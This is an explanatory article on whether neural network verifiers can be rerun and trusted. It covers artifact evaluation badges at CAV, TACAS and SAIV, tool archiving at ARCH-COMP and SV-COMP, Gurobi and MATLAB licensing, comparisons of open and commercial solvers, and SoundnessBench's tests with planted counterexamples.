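In 2024, CAV accepted tool papers only if their artifacts passed evaluation, and its *Artifact Evaluation* rules for 2025 kept that condition. In 2026, the result no longer affects acceptance, so a tool paper can appear at CAV without anyone outside the team having run the tool. A 2026 paper may lack a badge only because its authors didn't apply for one. Such changes are common elsewhere too. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, describe the process as inconsistent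 between conferences and even between years of the same conference.

SAIV, the most specialised of the three, asks for much less. Its *2nd CfP* (2026) strongly encourages authors to share the data behind experimental papers, but doesn't mention artifact evaluation. The symposium is small, with 28 submissions and 13 accepted papers in 2025, and its proceedings also included four papers from VNN-COMP (Giacobbe and Lukina, *Preface*, 2026). VNN-COMP partly compensates because its organisers install every entered tool on a new machine, but a SAIV paper about a tool that never competes gets no such test.

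CAV and TACAS both award three badges:

- **Available** means that the artifact is in a permanent public archive with a DOI, an identifier that keeps working if the file moves. GitHub doesn't qualify, because owners can delete or change what they put there.
- **Functional** means that the artifact is documented, complete and consistent with the paper, and that it runs. TACAS expects it to reproduce all or almost all of the key results.
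- **Reusable** sets a higher standard. At CAV, reviewers consider whether the dependencies are up to date and whether the tool works outside the supplied image.

Neither conference awards ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge. ETAPS advises its committees to be careful with this badge because it requires a subsequent study, which may be more than a committee can do in a few weeks. A standard evaluation cannot lead to the "Results Replicated" badge because reviewers use the authors' own artifact.

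CAV and ETAPS publish these rules but not the number of artifacts submitted or badges awarded. The TACAS 2026 committee had 84 members. Beyer and Winter recommend three reviews per artifact and three artifacts per reviewer, so by that rule the committee could review about 84 artifacts. Few of the submitted artifacts can have been neural network verifiers, since only one of the 56 accepted papers mentions verifying neural networks in its title, and it concerns graph networks.

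secartifacts' *Results* page for one computer security conference lists 114 evaluated artifacts, of which 112 earned the Available badge, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced. Nearly two in five artifacts did not earn the badge for reproducing the results, even though their authors had chosen to take part.

### A GPU as unusual hardware

CAV counts GPUs, quantum computers and neuromorphic processors as non-standard hardware that may prevent reviewers from reproducing all results, although neural network verifiers commonly use GPUs. For long experiments, CAV and TACAS also recommend supplying a representative subset that a laptop can finish in about eight hours.

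A verifier's paper may report results on 1,000 problems, with a limit of five minutes each on a data-centre GPU, while a reviewer may run 50 of them on a laptop processor. If half of those runs time out, the reviewer has to decide whether the laptop or the tool caused the timeouts. CAV warns that an artifact can't receive the Functional badge if such changes make the results inconsistent with the paper's trends. TACAS can exempt authors from some requirements because of GPUs, licences or extreme computing needs. Both policies are reasonable, but they mean that reviewers are least likely to check the large experiments on which a verifier's reputation for speed depends.

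### The machine-learning conferences

Many verification methods first appear at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. CROWN and β-CROWN were NeurIPS papers, and MN-BaB was an ICLR paper. All three conferences encourage authors to share code. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether they have provided code, and they may answer no if they explain why. ICLR invites an optional reproducibility statement. Through 2025, none of the three had a standing committee to install the code behind accepted papers or awarded badges like those at CAV.

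This difference matters because the most successful verifiers come largely from machine learning research. The conferences that accepted the papers behind α,β-CROWN did not require anyone to run the code first, so the tool's competition record is the best public evidence that outsiders can install it. Outsiders may never test a method unless it becomes part of a tool entered in a competition.

### What happens to artifacts afterwards

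*A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley et al., 2022) is the largest comparison of papers with and without badges. Its sample contains 3,650 papers from 64 editions of software engineering and programming language conferences between 2011 and 2020. It uses only ACM's proceedings, so it excludes CAV and TACAS.

The Available badge did what it was designed to do. At least one artifact link still worked for 740 of the 743 badged papers with a link, compared with 1,463 of 1,621 papers without the badge. The type of host explains much of the difference:

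| Host | Share of links broken |
|---|---|
| University or institute website | 23% |
| Project website | 14% |
| Personal website | 12% |
| Public code repository, such as GitHub | 4% |
| DOI or similar identifier | 1% |

Evaluation was much more weakly associated with upkeep. Winter and colleagues compared 900 GitHub repositories of papers that had passed evaluation with 1,020 others. The evaluated repositories had been changed more recently and developed for longer after publication, but the differences were small. The share of repositories inactive for longer than any given period differed by at most 8.6 percentage points between the groups. Evaluation may not have caused even this difference, because authors who already planned to continue a project had more reason to submit it.

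Authors also get little in return for the work. Winter and colleagues found no general increase in citations for papers with artifacts. Timperley, Herckis and colleagues studied artifact sharing in software engineering and concluded that neither creators nor reviewers get enough reward. A doctoral student who has just published a verifier therefore has good reason to start another paper instead of repairing the verifier.

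The most thorough recent attempt to run old artifacts is by Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*. They drew a random sample of 100 artifacts from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, with each year from 2015 to 2024 represented roughly in proportion to its number of runnable artifacts. Two experienced programmers spent about 650 hours on them:

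| Outcome | Artifacts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ran fully | 40 |
| Ran fully without any modification | 13 |
| Ran partly | 24 |
| Did not run | 36 |
| Ran fully and reproduced the original results | 14 |

Age can't fully explain the failures, since 61 of the 100 artifacts came from the last three years of the period. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation, because the second programmer retried all 37 artifacts that the first couldn't run and got only one to run, and only partly. Muttakin and colleagues mention an ICSE 2023 artifact with both the Available and Reusable badges whose user reported critical errors, possibly because files were missing. Their overall figures don't show how much badges help, because the sample wasn't limited to artifacts that had passed an evaluation.

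*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges* reports attempts to reuse 97 artifacts, all with the highest badge, from papers at two security conferences in 2020 and a more recent year. About 12 per cent were missing or incomplete. Of the remaining 85 or so, 27 per cent needed resources that were hard to obtain and 22 per cent didn't run within an hour. The other 43, or 44 per cent of the total, were reused successfully.

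The one-hour limit was strict, and a determined user would probably have got more artifacts to work. Excluding those that were incomplete or needed scarce resources, about 43 of 62 ran, a much higher rate than the overall figure. A neural network verifier that needs a particular GPU or a commercial licence could easily fall into the group the researchers couldn't try.

None of these studies reports neural network verifiers separately, so the 40 and 44 per cent figures cannot be applied to them directly. However, the main causes of failure, such as missing files, changed dependencies and scarce hardware, are the same ones that outsiders encountered with VeriGauge.

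### What a container preserves

A Docker image stores a program with its libraries, its version of Python and the system files it needs. A virtual machine image also includes its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Both can preserve software that is no longer easy to install. Muttakin and colleagues, for instance, needed Ubuntu 12.04 for an artifact from 2015. They couldn't get a machine with it in 2025, so they recreated the environment in Docker.

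A container uses the kernel and GPU driver of the computer it runs on. An image from 2020 can include that year's PyTorch and CUDA libraries, but they may not work on a newer card, as in the VeriGauge rerun. The virtual machine that TACAS supplies does not solve this problem, because it runs in VirtualBox, which gives programs no direct access to an Nvidia card. A commercial solver inside an image still needs a valid licence.

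An image built for x86 processors runs slowly, if at all, on a recent Apple laptop. CAV asks authors to state which type of processor they used.

People often use "Docker" for both the image and the Dockerfile. An image is a finished environment that runs without downloads. A Dockerfile is the list of commands that builds the image, and it has to download the parts again for each build, so it works only while the right versions are available. A careful author would archive both, since the Dockerfile also shows how to change the image.

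TACAS now lets artifacts download third-party software during installation, at the authors' own risk, and asks them to specify exact versions. This makes submission easier, but the artifact is likely to stop working sooner. The CAV 2025 artifact for intelligent-control-lab's *ModelVerification.jl* (2025), a neural network verifier written in Julia, is a 139-megabyte file on the public archive Zenodo. That is far smaller than most images with GPU libraries, so a new user may have to download some dependencies separately.

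The standard environment can become outdated quickly. The TACAS 2026 virtual machine used Ubuntu 25.04, a release with nine months of support. That support ended in January 2026, while reviewers were still evaluating artifacts for research papers. A virtual machine with an unsupported operating system can still run offline, but installing new software on it becomes harder.

Despite these limits, authors who supply containers do more than is usual in some fields. *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts* (Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba, 2025) reports that 77 per cent of artifacts from five computer systems conferences in 2023 came without a container or virtual machine.

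### ARCH-COMP, with a Dockerfile for every tool

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify systems whose state changes continuously, such as vehicles. One category covers neural networks that control such systems. In its cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The verifier must show that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed in metres per second. The network chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, so the verifier must analyse 50 steps, with each output affecting the next input.

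Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describe what happens to a tool:

1. The developers write a Dockerfile that installs the tool and all its dependencies, and a script that runs every benchmark.
2. They upload both, with the code, as a zip file.
3. A server builds the environment and runs the script. All tools use the same machine, which has a 64-core AMD processor and 995 GB of memory.
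4. The developers inspect the results and the log. If something has failed, they can revise the tool and submit it again.
5. Once they approve the results, the system publishes them with the submission in a public archive, sorted by year, category and tool.

All eleven entries in the 2026 repeatability evaluation passed, but developers could keep trying until their tool worked, which makes the result less impressive. The entries came from only seven tools, as CORA and JuliaReach each entered three categories. Four of the seven categories had no tools in the evaluation.

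*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools for neural network control, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four. Each year had twelve benchmarks.

| Tool | Developers | Main software it uses | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | MATLAB | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN-Reach | University of Illinois | auto_LiRPA and Flow* | Yes | Yes |
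| immrax | Georgia Institute of Technology | JAX | Yes | Yes |
| JuliaReach | Universities in Denmark, Mexico and Uruguay | Julia | Yes | Yes |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | MATLAB, with CORA for nonlinear systems | Yes | No |

Vanderbilt was still maintaining NNV in 2026, so its team may simply have been too busy with n2v and a new release to enter.

Rerunning a tool may not reveal that it solved the wrong problem. In the benchmarks, a network reads the system's state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant between readings. In 2025, immrax could only model a network that reacts continuously, so it solved a slightly different problem from the other tools. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute conflicting results on two benchmarks to this difference. Anyone who reran immrax's container would get the same results, with the same mismatch.

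ARCH-COMP's archive gives future users much more than a link to a repository, including reference results and one script that repeats the whole evaluation. But its Dockerfiles only contain instructions for building the images, so unless someone also keeps the built images, a user in ten years will depend on the old packages still being online. Holzinger and Ladner want to bring all categories into the system, but the 2026 server's specification lists no GPU, which would be a serious limitation for most of the tools in VNN-COMP.

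### How software verification keeps its old tools

SV-COMP, the competition for verifiers of ordinary programs, has gone furthest in preserving tools. Beyer and Strejček list conserving tools for later use among its aims in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. Each team puts an archive of its tool on Zenodo, then adds a short file to a shared collection, FM-Tools. This file records the archive's DOI, the default options and whom to contact. A program called FM-Weck repeatedly checks whether the tools run in the competition's environment. Entrants must also use a licence that lets anyone run the tool and publish the results.

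Because of these archives, a verifier can stay in the competition after its developers leave. SV-COMP ran 74 verification tools in 2026, but only 45 had a team supporting them that year. The organisers left the other 29 out of the rankings. When SV-COMP stopped accepting an old file format for recording why a C program is correct, it made an exception for verifiers without an active team. VNN-COMP's switch to VNN-LIB 2.0, by contrast, will exclude any old tool that nobody adapts.

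In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz show how easy an archived tool can be to use. They gave Claude Code access to FM-Tools, which covers more than 60 verifiers, and asked it to check a C program for memory errors. The agent looked up the 2026 results, chose PredatorHP because it had the best score on similar programs, and ran it in a container, all in less than two minutes. The newest version of PredatorHP in the collection was from the 2024 competition, so the tool had apparently not needed an update for two years.

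Neural network verification has no full equivalent. VNN-COMP's reports link to each entry's repository, which the owner can delete, and DNNV and Auto-Verify covered only some of the tools. ARCH-COMP's archive comes closest, but it covers only a handful of neural network tools, all for control systems.

Such an archive would be harder to build than SV-COMP's because of hardware. Beyer and Strejček ran their competition on a university cluster of 168 identical machines and needed no GPUs, so a container covers nearly everything a tool depends on. Seventeen tools that entered VNN-COMP before 2026 had dropped out by that year. Rerunning all of them on every benchmark would cost at most about $7,500, based on the earlier upper estimate of $440 per tool. Getting them to start would be much harder, because nobody archived them in a standard form while they still ran.

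Starting with current tools would be much easier. SAIV already invites VNN-COMP teams to publish papers about their entries. The organisers could ask each team for a DOI and a Docker image at the same time, when the tool has just passed an installation test.

### How to read a badge

A Functional badge doesn't certify that a verifier is sound. With clear instructions, the three-point sampler from earlier could meet all of CAV's listed criteria for the badge, because its false proof is repeatable. An expert might notice the mistake, but CAV tells authors to write their instructions for any computer science graduate, with no expertise in their field assumed.

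In 2025 CAV also asked reviewers whether the artifact documented how the tool was tested for correctness, for example by comparing its answers with another tool's. CAV's 2026 criteria don't list this question, although ETAPS still asks for appropriate evidence of verification and validation.

The badge shows that the tool ran on a reviewer's machine around the time of publication and supported the paper's main results, sometimes on a reduced set of experiments. This helps anyone who wants to repeat those experiments soon afterwards. It is weak evidence that the tool will run on newer hardware or accept a different network, and it doesn't commit anyone to maintaining the tool.

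The Available badge may be more useful to someone who wants to revive an old verifier, because it leads to the exact version that the authors archived. The licence is still worth checking, because CAV requires only that it let people run and examine the artifact. The licence may forbid them to modify the code or even to try it on new benchmarks.

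## Dependence on Gurobi, MATLAB and other licensed software

Someone with a verifier's code and the right libraries may still lack a licence to run it. Nine of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 require or can use software that isn't free for everyone. Six of them work with the commercial solver Gurobi, two need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed-source. University researchers get Gurobi free, so they can easily overlook the dependence until someone leaves the university or tries to run the tool in a container.

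### What a MILP solver does

A MILP solver takes a list of linear constraints and a quantity to maximise, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier has to describe it indirectly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), the paper behind MIPVerify, does this with one extra variable a for each ReLU, which equals 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For h = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are

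h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ x + 1 − a, h ≤ a, with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the last inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. Then h ≥ x allows only x ≤ 0, where the ReLU is off. The third inequality becomes h ≤ x + 1, which holds anyway because x is at least −1.

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ x, which together with h ≥ x gives h = x. Since h can't be negative, neither can x, and h ≤ 1 holds because x is at most 1. In both cases h equals ReLU(x), so the encoding is exact.

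The encoding is exact only if the limits on x are correct. If a verifier wrongly took 0.5 as the upper limit, the last constraint would become h ≤ 0.5a. That would exclude every x above 0.5, and the solver could miss a counterexample there.

The small network from earlier also has a second unit, h2 = ReLU(−x), which needs the same constraints with −x in place of x and its own variable b. To check that y = h1 + h2 stays below 1.5, the verifier uses the solver to find the maximum of h1 + h2. The solver first lets a and b take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary LP. Adding the two upper limits on h1 gives 2h1 ≤ x + 1, or h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is the line α,β-CROWN uses. The LP therefore proves the property without splitting, as α,β-CROWN did.

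The LP alone is often too loose. At x = 0 it allows a = 0.5 and h1 = 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0. When this matters, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which is branch and bound with an LP at each step.

Running time depends heavily on how many ReLUs need an integer variable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), which used the MIPVerify method, explains that the verifier omits the variable for any ReLU it can show is always on or always off. In one MNIST network trained to be robust, an average of 116 of the 4,804 ReLUs were undecided and so needed a variable.

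### Where verifiers call a solver

Some verifiers call an LP solver before the main search. MIPVerify, for example, solves LPs by default to tighten the bounds on individual units. This takes longer than interval arithmetic, but it leaves fewer undecided ReLUs, which makes the MILP easier to solve.

Others, including NeuralSAT, call a solver during the search. Tools based on star sets, such as nnenum and n2v, must solve an LP to find the largest value a unit can take within a star, because the star's constraints Pα ≤ q are linear inequalities. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, lets users pass parts of its branch and bound to a MILP solver under certain conditions. α,β-CROWN uses a full MILP for smaller networks.

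Bound propagation has replaced conventional solvers for much of this work because its matrix operations suit a GPU, whereas those solvers process LPs on the CPU. SuperSimple and Agate use no LP or MILP solver. PyRAT relies on abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval propagation. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) present these methods as a way to avoid the heavy computation that MILP and logic solvers require.

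A solver can still be the faster choice on small problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for attacks that can alter only a few pixels, by any amount. When the verifier can't split a case further, it passes the case to Gurobi. When its developers used α,β-CROWN for those cases instead, verification took ten times as long on average. They tested this only on the smallest network in their benchmark, where a GPU method benefits least from parallelism, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

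### What the 2026 competition tools need

Ladner and colleagues give each tool's licence needs twice, in a summary table and in the team's own description. The two don't always agree.

| Tool | Summary table | Team's description |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi | Gurobi for certain benchmarks |
| ACT | Gurobi, optional | Gurobi, optional |
| Agate | None | None mentioned |
| Bright | None | Gurobi |
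| CORA | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi | Gurobi |
| nnenum | None | Gurobi, optional; GLPK by default |
| NNV | MATLAB | MATLAB |
| n2v | None | None; uses HiGHS |
| PyRAT | Closed-source CEA licence | The same, free for academic research |
| SobolBox | None | None |
| SuperSimple | None | None |
| vibecheck | None | Gurobi |

According to the tool descriptions, only Agate, n2v, SobolBox and SuperSimple run without a licence, although the summary suggests that seven tools do. Of these four, n2v placed highest, in eighth. Agate and n2v still used some proprietary software, since they ran on machines with Nvidia GPUs, which need Nvidia's own driver.

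The entries for Bright and vibecheck name Gurobi without calling it optional. Both tools rely mainly on bound propagation, so they may be able to solve many problems without Gurobi. A new user would have to test this or read the code to find out. The summary for 2025 by Kaulen and colleagues also omitted nnenum's optional use of Gurobi.

### Who can use Gurobi for free

Gurobi's *Pricing and Licensing* page and the company's support pages set out several routes to a licence:

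| User | Cost | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Student, teacher or other staff at a degree-granting institution | Free | Research, teaching and coursework only; renewable |
| Researcher at an institute that awards no degrees | Possibly free | Must apply to the company |
| Recent graduate in a job | Free for one year | Degree within the past 24 months; manager's approval |
| Company | Free trial, then an annual subscription | Price on request |
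| Anyone else, for non-commercial use | Free | At most 2,000 variables and 2,000 linear constraints |

An academic user first registers for an account and requests a licence on Gurobi's website. According to the company's *Always Free for Academics*, the user then runs a small program, grbgetkey, with a code from the site to save a licence file. The computer must be on the university's network during this step, either directly or through a VPN.

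Gurobi offers individual academics two main types of licence. A named-user licence covers one person on one machine for up to a year and works offline after activation, but not in a container. A web licence works on any machine and in containers, but the user has to extend it after 90 days, and the program must stay connected to Gurobi's servers while it runs. The web licence also allows only two jobs at a time by default, a tight limit for a study with thousands of verification problems. Universities can get a free site licence for many users, who must be on the university's network.

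Competition entries run on rented machines outside the university network, so the web licence is the natural choice for them. It is less suitable for an artifact because Gurobi doesn't allow users to share its keys. Authors therefore can't include a working licence in a published Docker image, and each reviewer or later user has to get their own.

Gurobi's Python package includes a size-limited version that people can use without registering. It is enough for the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a direct encoding needs about 910 variables and about 1,200 constraints. The variables are five inputs, five outputs and three for each ReLU (its input, its output and a binary variable). Most image networks are too large. For a set of verification problems that Google DeepMind published, *Learning a Large Neighborhood Search Algorithm for Mixed Integer Programs* (2021)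 gives a typical size of 7,142 variables and 6,531 constraints, more than three times each limit.

The licence for the size-limited version also expires. According to Gurobi, the licence in version 9 of the package ended in October 2023, the one in version 10 in October 2024, and the one in version 11 in November 2025. A verifier that requires version 9 and solved small problems in early 2023 would have stopped working by the end of that year, even on an unchanged computer. A full licence would fix this, but the error message mentions only an expired licence, which is confusing for users who did not know they had one.

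These terms matter most when a verifier's author graduates. A former student who joins a company loses the academic licence. Gurobi's programme for recent graduates provides a replacement for one year, but it requires proof of graduation and employment and allows only one such licence per department. After that, someone who still maintains the verifier in their spare time has only the size-limited version unless their employer buys a subscription. The same limits give independent developers like David Shriver, who wrote Agate, a reason to avoid Gurobi.

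### Running an old version of Gurobi

Rerunning an old verifier may require the solver version it was written for. Gurobi has kept many old versions available. Its older website has listed installers for versions 8.1.0 and 9.1.1, both marked as unsupported and obsolete. Users can also install specific versions from 9.1 onwards with pip, the standard Python package installer. A pip installation would not be enough for ERAN, whose instructions require users to compile part of the full Gurobi distribution.

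A new licence works with old versions, although the website doesn't make this obvious. In the support thread *Academic licenses for version 8.1 for backwards comparability*, a researcher wanted to compare a method with results computed in version 8.1 but could only get a licence for version 9. The company replied that its licences also cover earlier versions.

Starting with version 10, Gurobi supports each major version for three years and then stops fixing it. Support for 9.1.2, the version that ERAN needs, ended in November 2023, and support for version 10 ended in November 2025. An unsupported version still runs on a compatible system. Gurobi lists Python 2.7 and 3.7 to 3.10 as compatible with Gurobi 9.5, so keeping the old solver also means keeping an old version of Python.

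Containers are the usual way to preserve old software with its dependencies, but Gurobi's licence terms limit their use. The named-user licence doesn't work in a container, and the academic web licence requires Gurobi 10 or later, so a researcher can't use either to run ERAN with Gurobi 9.1.2 in Docker. A site licence would allow it, if the university has one and the container runs on the university's network.

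The software may allow more than the published terms do. A user of the University of Geneva's computing cluster reported in *Gurobi 9.5.0 license not available* that version 9.5.0 rejected a web licence with the message that the service was "only available for container environments". This suggests that the same licence might have worked inside a container, although the current academic terms don't guarantee it.

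### MATLAB, CPLEX and PyRAT

CORA and NNV are written in MATLAB, so their users can't replace it as they might replace a solver. Most researchers use a licence their university has bought, and users elsewhere generally have to buy their own. Vanderbilt's n2v doesn't need MATLAB, but the version of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues describe still requires it.

CPLEX, from IBM, is the other well-known commercial MILP solver. It matters less here because none of the thirteen teams in 2026 names it. IBM has long offered academics free copies, so outsiders face practical difficulties similar to those with Gurobi.

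With PyRAT, the restriction applies to the verifier itself. CEA-List, which develops it, offers a free licence for academic research, but commercial users must reach an agreement with the institute. CEA has developed PyRAT since 2019 and used it in projects with industrial partners, so it has a reason to keep control of the code. The arrangement may also help fund the permanent staff who maintain it.

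PyRAT is closed source, which makes its correctness harder to check. Lemesle and colleagues explain its mathematics in detail, including how it rounds each floating-point operation in the pessimistic direction so that the true result always lies within the computed range. They add that this mode works only on a CPU and that users can switch it off for speed. An outsider could write a new program from the paper, but can't read PyRAT's code to confirm that it matches the paper. If CEA withdrew the tool, nobody else could legally repair an old copy unless their licence allowed it.

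### How the open solvers compare

The most direct comparison of solvers on verification problems is in an appendix to the MIPVerify paper. It describes running the same verifier with three solvers on one MNIST network. The task was to find the share of test images that the network could be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Solver | Mean time per image | Share of images that can be fooled | Undecided |
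|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 7.5.2 | 3.5 seconds | 4.38% | 0% |
| Cbc (open source) | 18.9 seconds | 4.30% to 4.82% | 0.52% |
| GLPK (open source) | 35.8 seconds | 3.50% to 7.30% | 3.80% |

Gurobi was about five times as fast as Cbc and ten times as fast as GLPK. Cbc and GLPK ran out of time on some images, so the verifier could only give a range with each of them, but Gurobi's figure lies within both ranges. For a network like this one, a user without a Gurobi licence who was willing to wait longer could have obtained nearly the same result with Cbc.

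But this was an easy network. With Gurobi, more than 95 per cent of the images needed no branching. On another MNIST network, trained with a standard attack, Gurobi averaged 136 seconds per image. A tenfold difference would matter much more there, since many problems that Gurobi settles in minutes would time out with GLPK. The comparison is also old. Gurobi stopped supporting version 7.5.2 in 2019, and the open solvers have also changed since.

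SCIP is a more powerful open solver than GLPK, and machine-learning researchers have tested it on DeepMind's set of verification problems. *Learning To Cut By Looking Ahead* (2022) reports a median solving time of about 24 seconds, with 745 branching steps, on selected test problems from this set. That would be fast enough for many uses, but the median doesn't show how long the hard problems take.

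*Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) compares a tuned version of SCIP with a solver that uses trained neural networks to guide its search. The measure was the gap between the best solution found and the bound the solver has proved, which is zero once a solution is proved optimal. At long time limits, the trained solver's average gap on verification problems was more than 100,000 times smaller, so SCIP's general-purpose search left a lot of room for improvement on these problems. Gurobi wasn't the baseline in that experiment, so the result doesn't show how SCIP compares with it.

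SCIP has also had a reliability problem on the same data. *Apollo-MILP* (2025) reports that tuning SCIP's presolve, the step that simplifies a problem before the search, can make SCIP report an infeasible solution as feasible, and switches that option off for this reason. If a verifier asks the solver for an input that violates a property, this error produces a false counterexample, which anyone can detect by running the network on it. It would be worse for the solver to wrongly report that no such input exists, because the verifier would then have a false proof. Commercial solvers can make both errors too, because they also use rounded numbers and small tolerances.

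The verifiers that use open solvers provide limited evidence of how those solvers compare with Gurobi in speed. nnenum offers Gurobi alongside GLPK, which suggests that some users wanted more speed or already had a licence. n2v sends batches of LPs to HiGHS, but its developers don't report how long the same LPs take in Gurobi. Its competition score doesn't show the solver's effect either, because n2v differs from the higher-placed tools in many other ways. Someone could easily settle the question by running nnenum with both solvers on the same machine and publishing the times.

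### Warm starts and a hidden need for Gurobi

Researchers sometimes need to see or change what happens inside the solver. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to save time on series of similar problems, such as checking the same image with a slightly larger perturbation each time. They wanted to start each problem from the solver's search tree and extra constraints for the previous one.

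Gurobi and CPLEX both support warm starts, which reuse work from an earlier solve, but don't publicly document what they reuse. Bosman and colleagues needed that information because a constraint that is valid for a small perturbation may be wrong for a larger one, so they chose SYMPHONY, the only open-source MILP solver they knew to support warm starts directly. Warm starts reduced the running time in most cases and settled some problems that had timed out from a fresh start. Bosman and colleagues caution that nobody has compared SYMPHONY with the leading solvers on verification problems, so its absolute times may be poor.

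Their experiment still needed Gurobi to produce the MILP. They used Marabou, which builds the problem through Gurobi and can have Gurobi save it to a file. They changed Marabou to stop at that point, then gave the file to SYMPHONY. A researcher who wants to repeat the whole process needs a Gurobi licence, even though SYMPHONY solves the problem.

The switch also required translating the exported files, which contained a type of constraint that SYMPHONY can't read, in which a 0-or-1 variable turns another constraint on or off. Bosman and colleagues rewrote each one in the form used for the ReLU above, with the variable's upper limit as the constant. Where the file gave no upper limit, their program used 100. If the variable could exceed 100, this would exclude allowed values and could hide a counterexample. Replacing a solver therefore involves checking the translation as well as the new solver's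 speed.

### Professional upkeep and restricted access

Academic teams have good reasons to keep using Gurobi. A fast MILP solver takes specialists many years to write, and few verification groups could maintain one alongside their own tool. Gurobi has released a major version every November since 2022. Gurobi (2026) reports that version 14.0, from November 2026, improves average running time over version 13.0 by 26 per cent on MILPs and 24 per cent on one of the main LP methods. The company measured this on its own collection of customers' problems, so the gain on verification problems could be quite different, but a verifier's developers may get some of it just by installing the new version.

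Faster solvers also make old results harder to match. Someone who reruns a 2021 experiment with a current version of Gurobi may find that problems that once timed out now finish, and mistakenly credit the verifier for the solver's improvement. Even the same version can give slightly different results from run to run. The FocusBranch developers warn that timing noise affected how their original program planned its search, so a rerun could change the outcome of problems close to the time limit. They have since made the plans repeatable.

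Closed code is a more serious disadvantage for a verifier than for most of Gurobi's customers. An airline can check a crew schedule by looking at it, but a verifier often relies on the solver to establish that no violating input exists, and outsiders can't inspect Gurobi's code to check how it reached that result. Open code allows independent review, but few users will read a solver's source, and SCIP's presolve problem shows that open code doesn't guarantee correct answers.

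Developers can get most of the benefits of both commercial and open-source solvers by making the solver interchangeable. FocusBranch's proof of soundness requires only that its solver be sound, so in principle any sound MILP solver could replace Gurobi. nnenum already lets users choose their solver. Supporting two solvers means more code to test, but a coding agent could now write much of the second interface. An author could run the large experiments with Gurobi and include a slower HiGHS configuration in the artifact, so that a reviewer without a university account could run the smaller experiments.

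## Tests with known answers

A verifier that installs and runs may still give wrong answers. The correct answers to most benchmark problems are unknown, so a false proof in VNN-COMP earns full points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, after filtering out problems for which a standard attack found a counterexample. Marabou reported every property as proved, and no other tool could refute these results. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

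The same benchmark had a similar result in 2026. ACT, a new tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may suit transformers, and nobody has refuted any of its 200 proofs, but the competition had no way to confirm the 77 that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle. Those 77 accounted for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost, out of 2,400 available.

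The competition rarely catches a bad proof. SobolBox, for example, uses an unsound method, but it reported 204 properties as proved and received only two penalties. On cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain a known mistake. They picked a random input and a second point near the edge of the allowed region around it, then trained a network to misclassify the second point and classify the rest of the region correctly. One part of the training objective raised a wrong class's score above the correct class's score at the second point, but only until the lead reached 0.01, since a larger lead would have made the mistake easier to find. The other part trained the network to resist repeated attacks. These aims conflict, and fixing one spot tended to break another,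 so each round of training also reused attacks from the previous 300 rounds.

They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with up to 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and kept only the planted counterexamples that every attack had missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. Each network also came with ten ordinary problems, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

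The next table gives the number of planted counterexamples for which each verifier reported a false proof. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou couldn't read the transformers, so their counts cover fewer problems.

| Verifier | False proofs | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLUs and similar units | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
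| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 | 206 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. The bug affected average pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with their mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In networks where it moves by less, so that windows overlap, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have exposed the errors, because both tools produced the same false proofs.

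Marabou produced its false proofs on networks with the smooth tanh activation and on transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how Marabou interacts with part of Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

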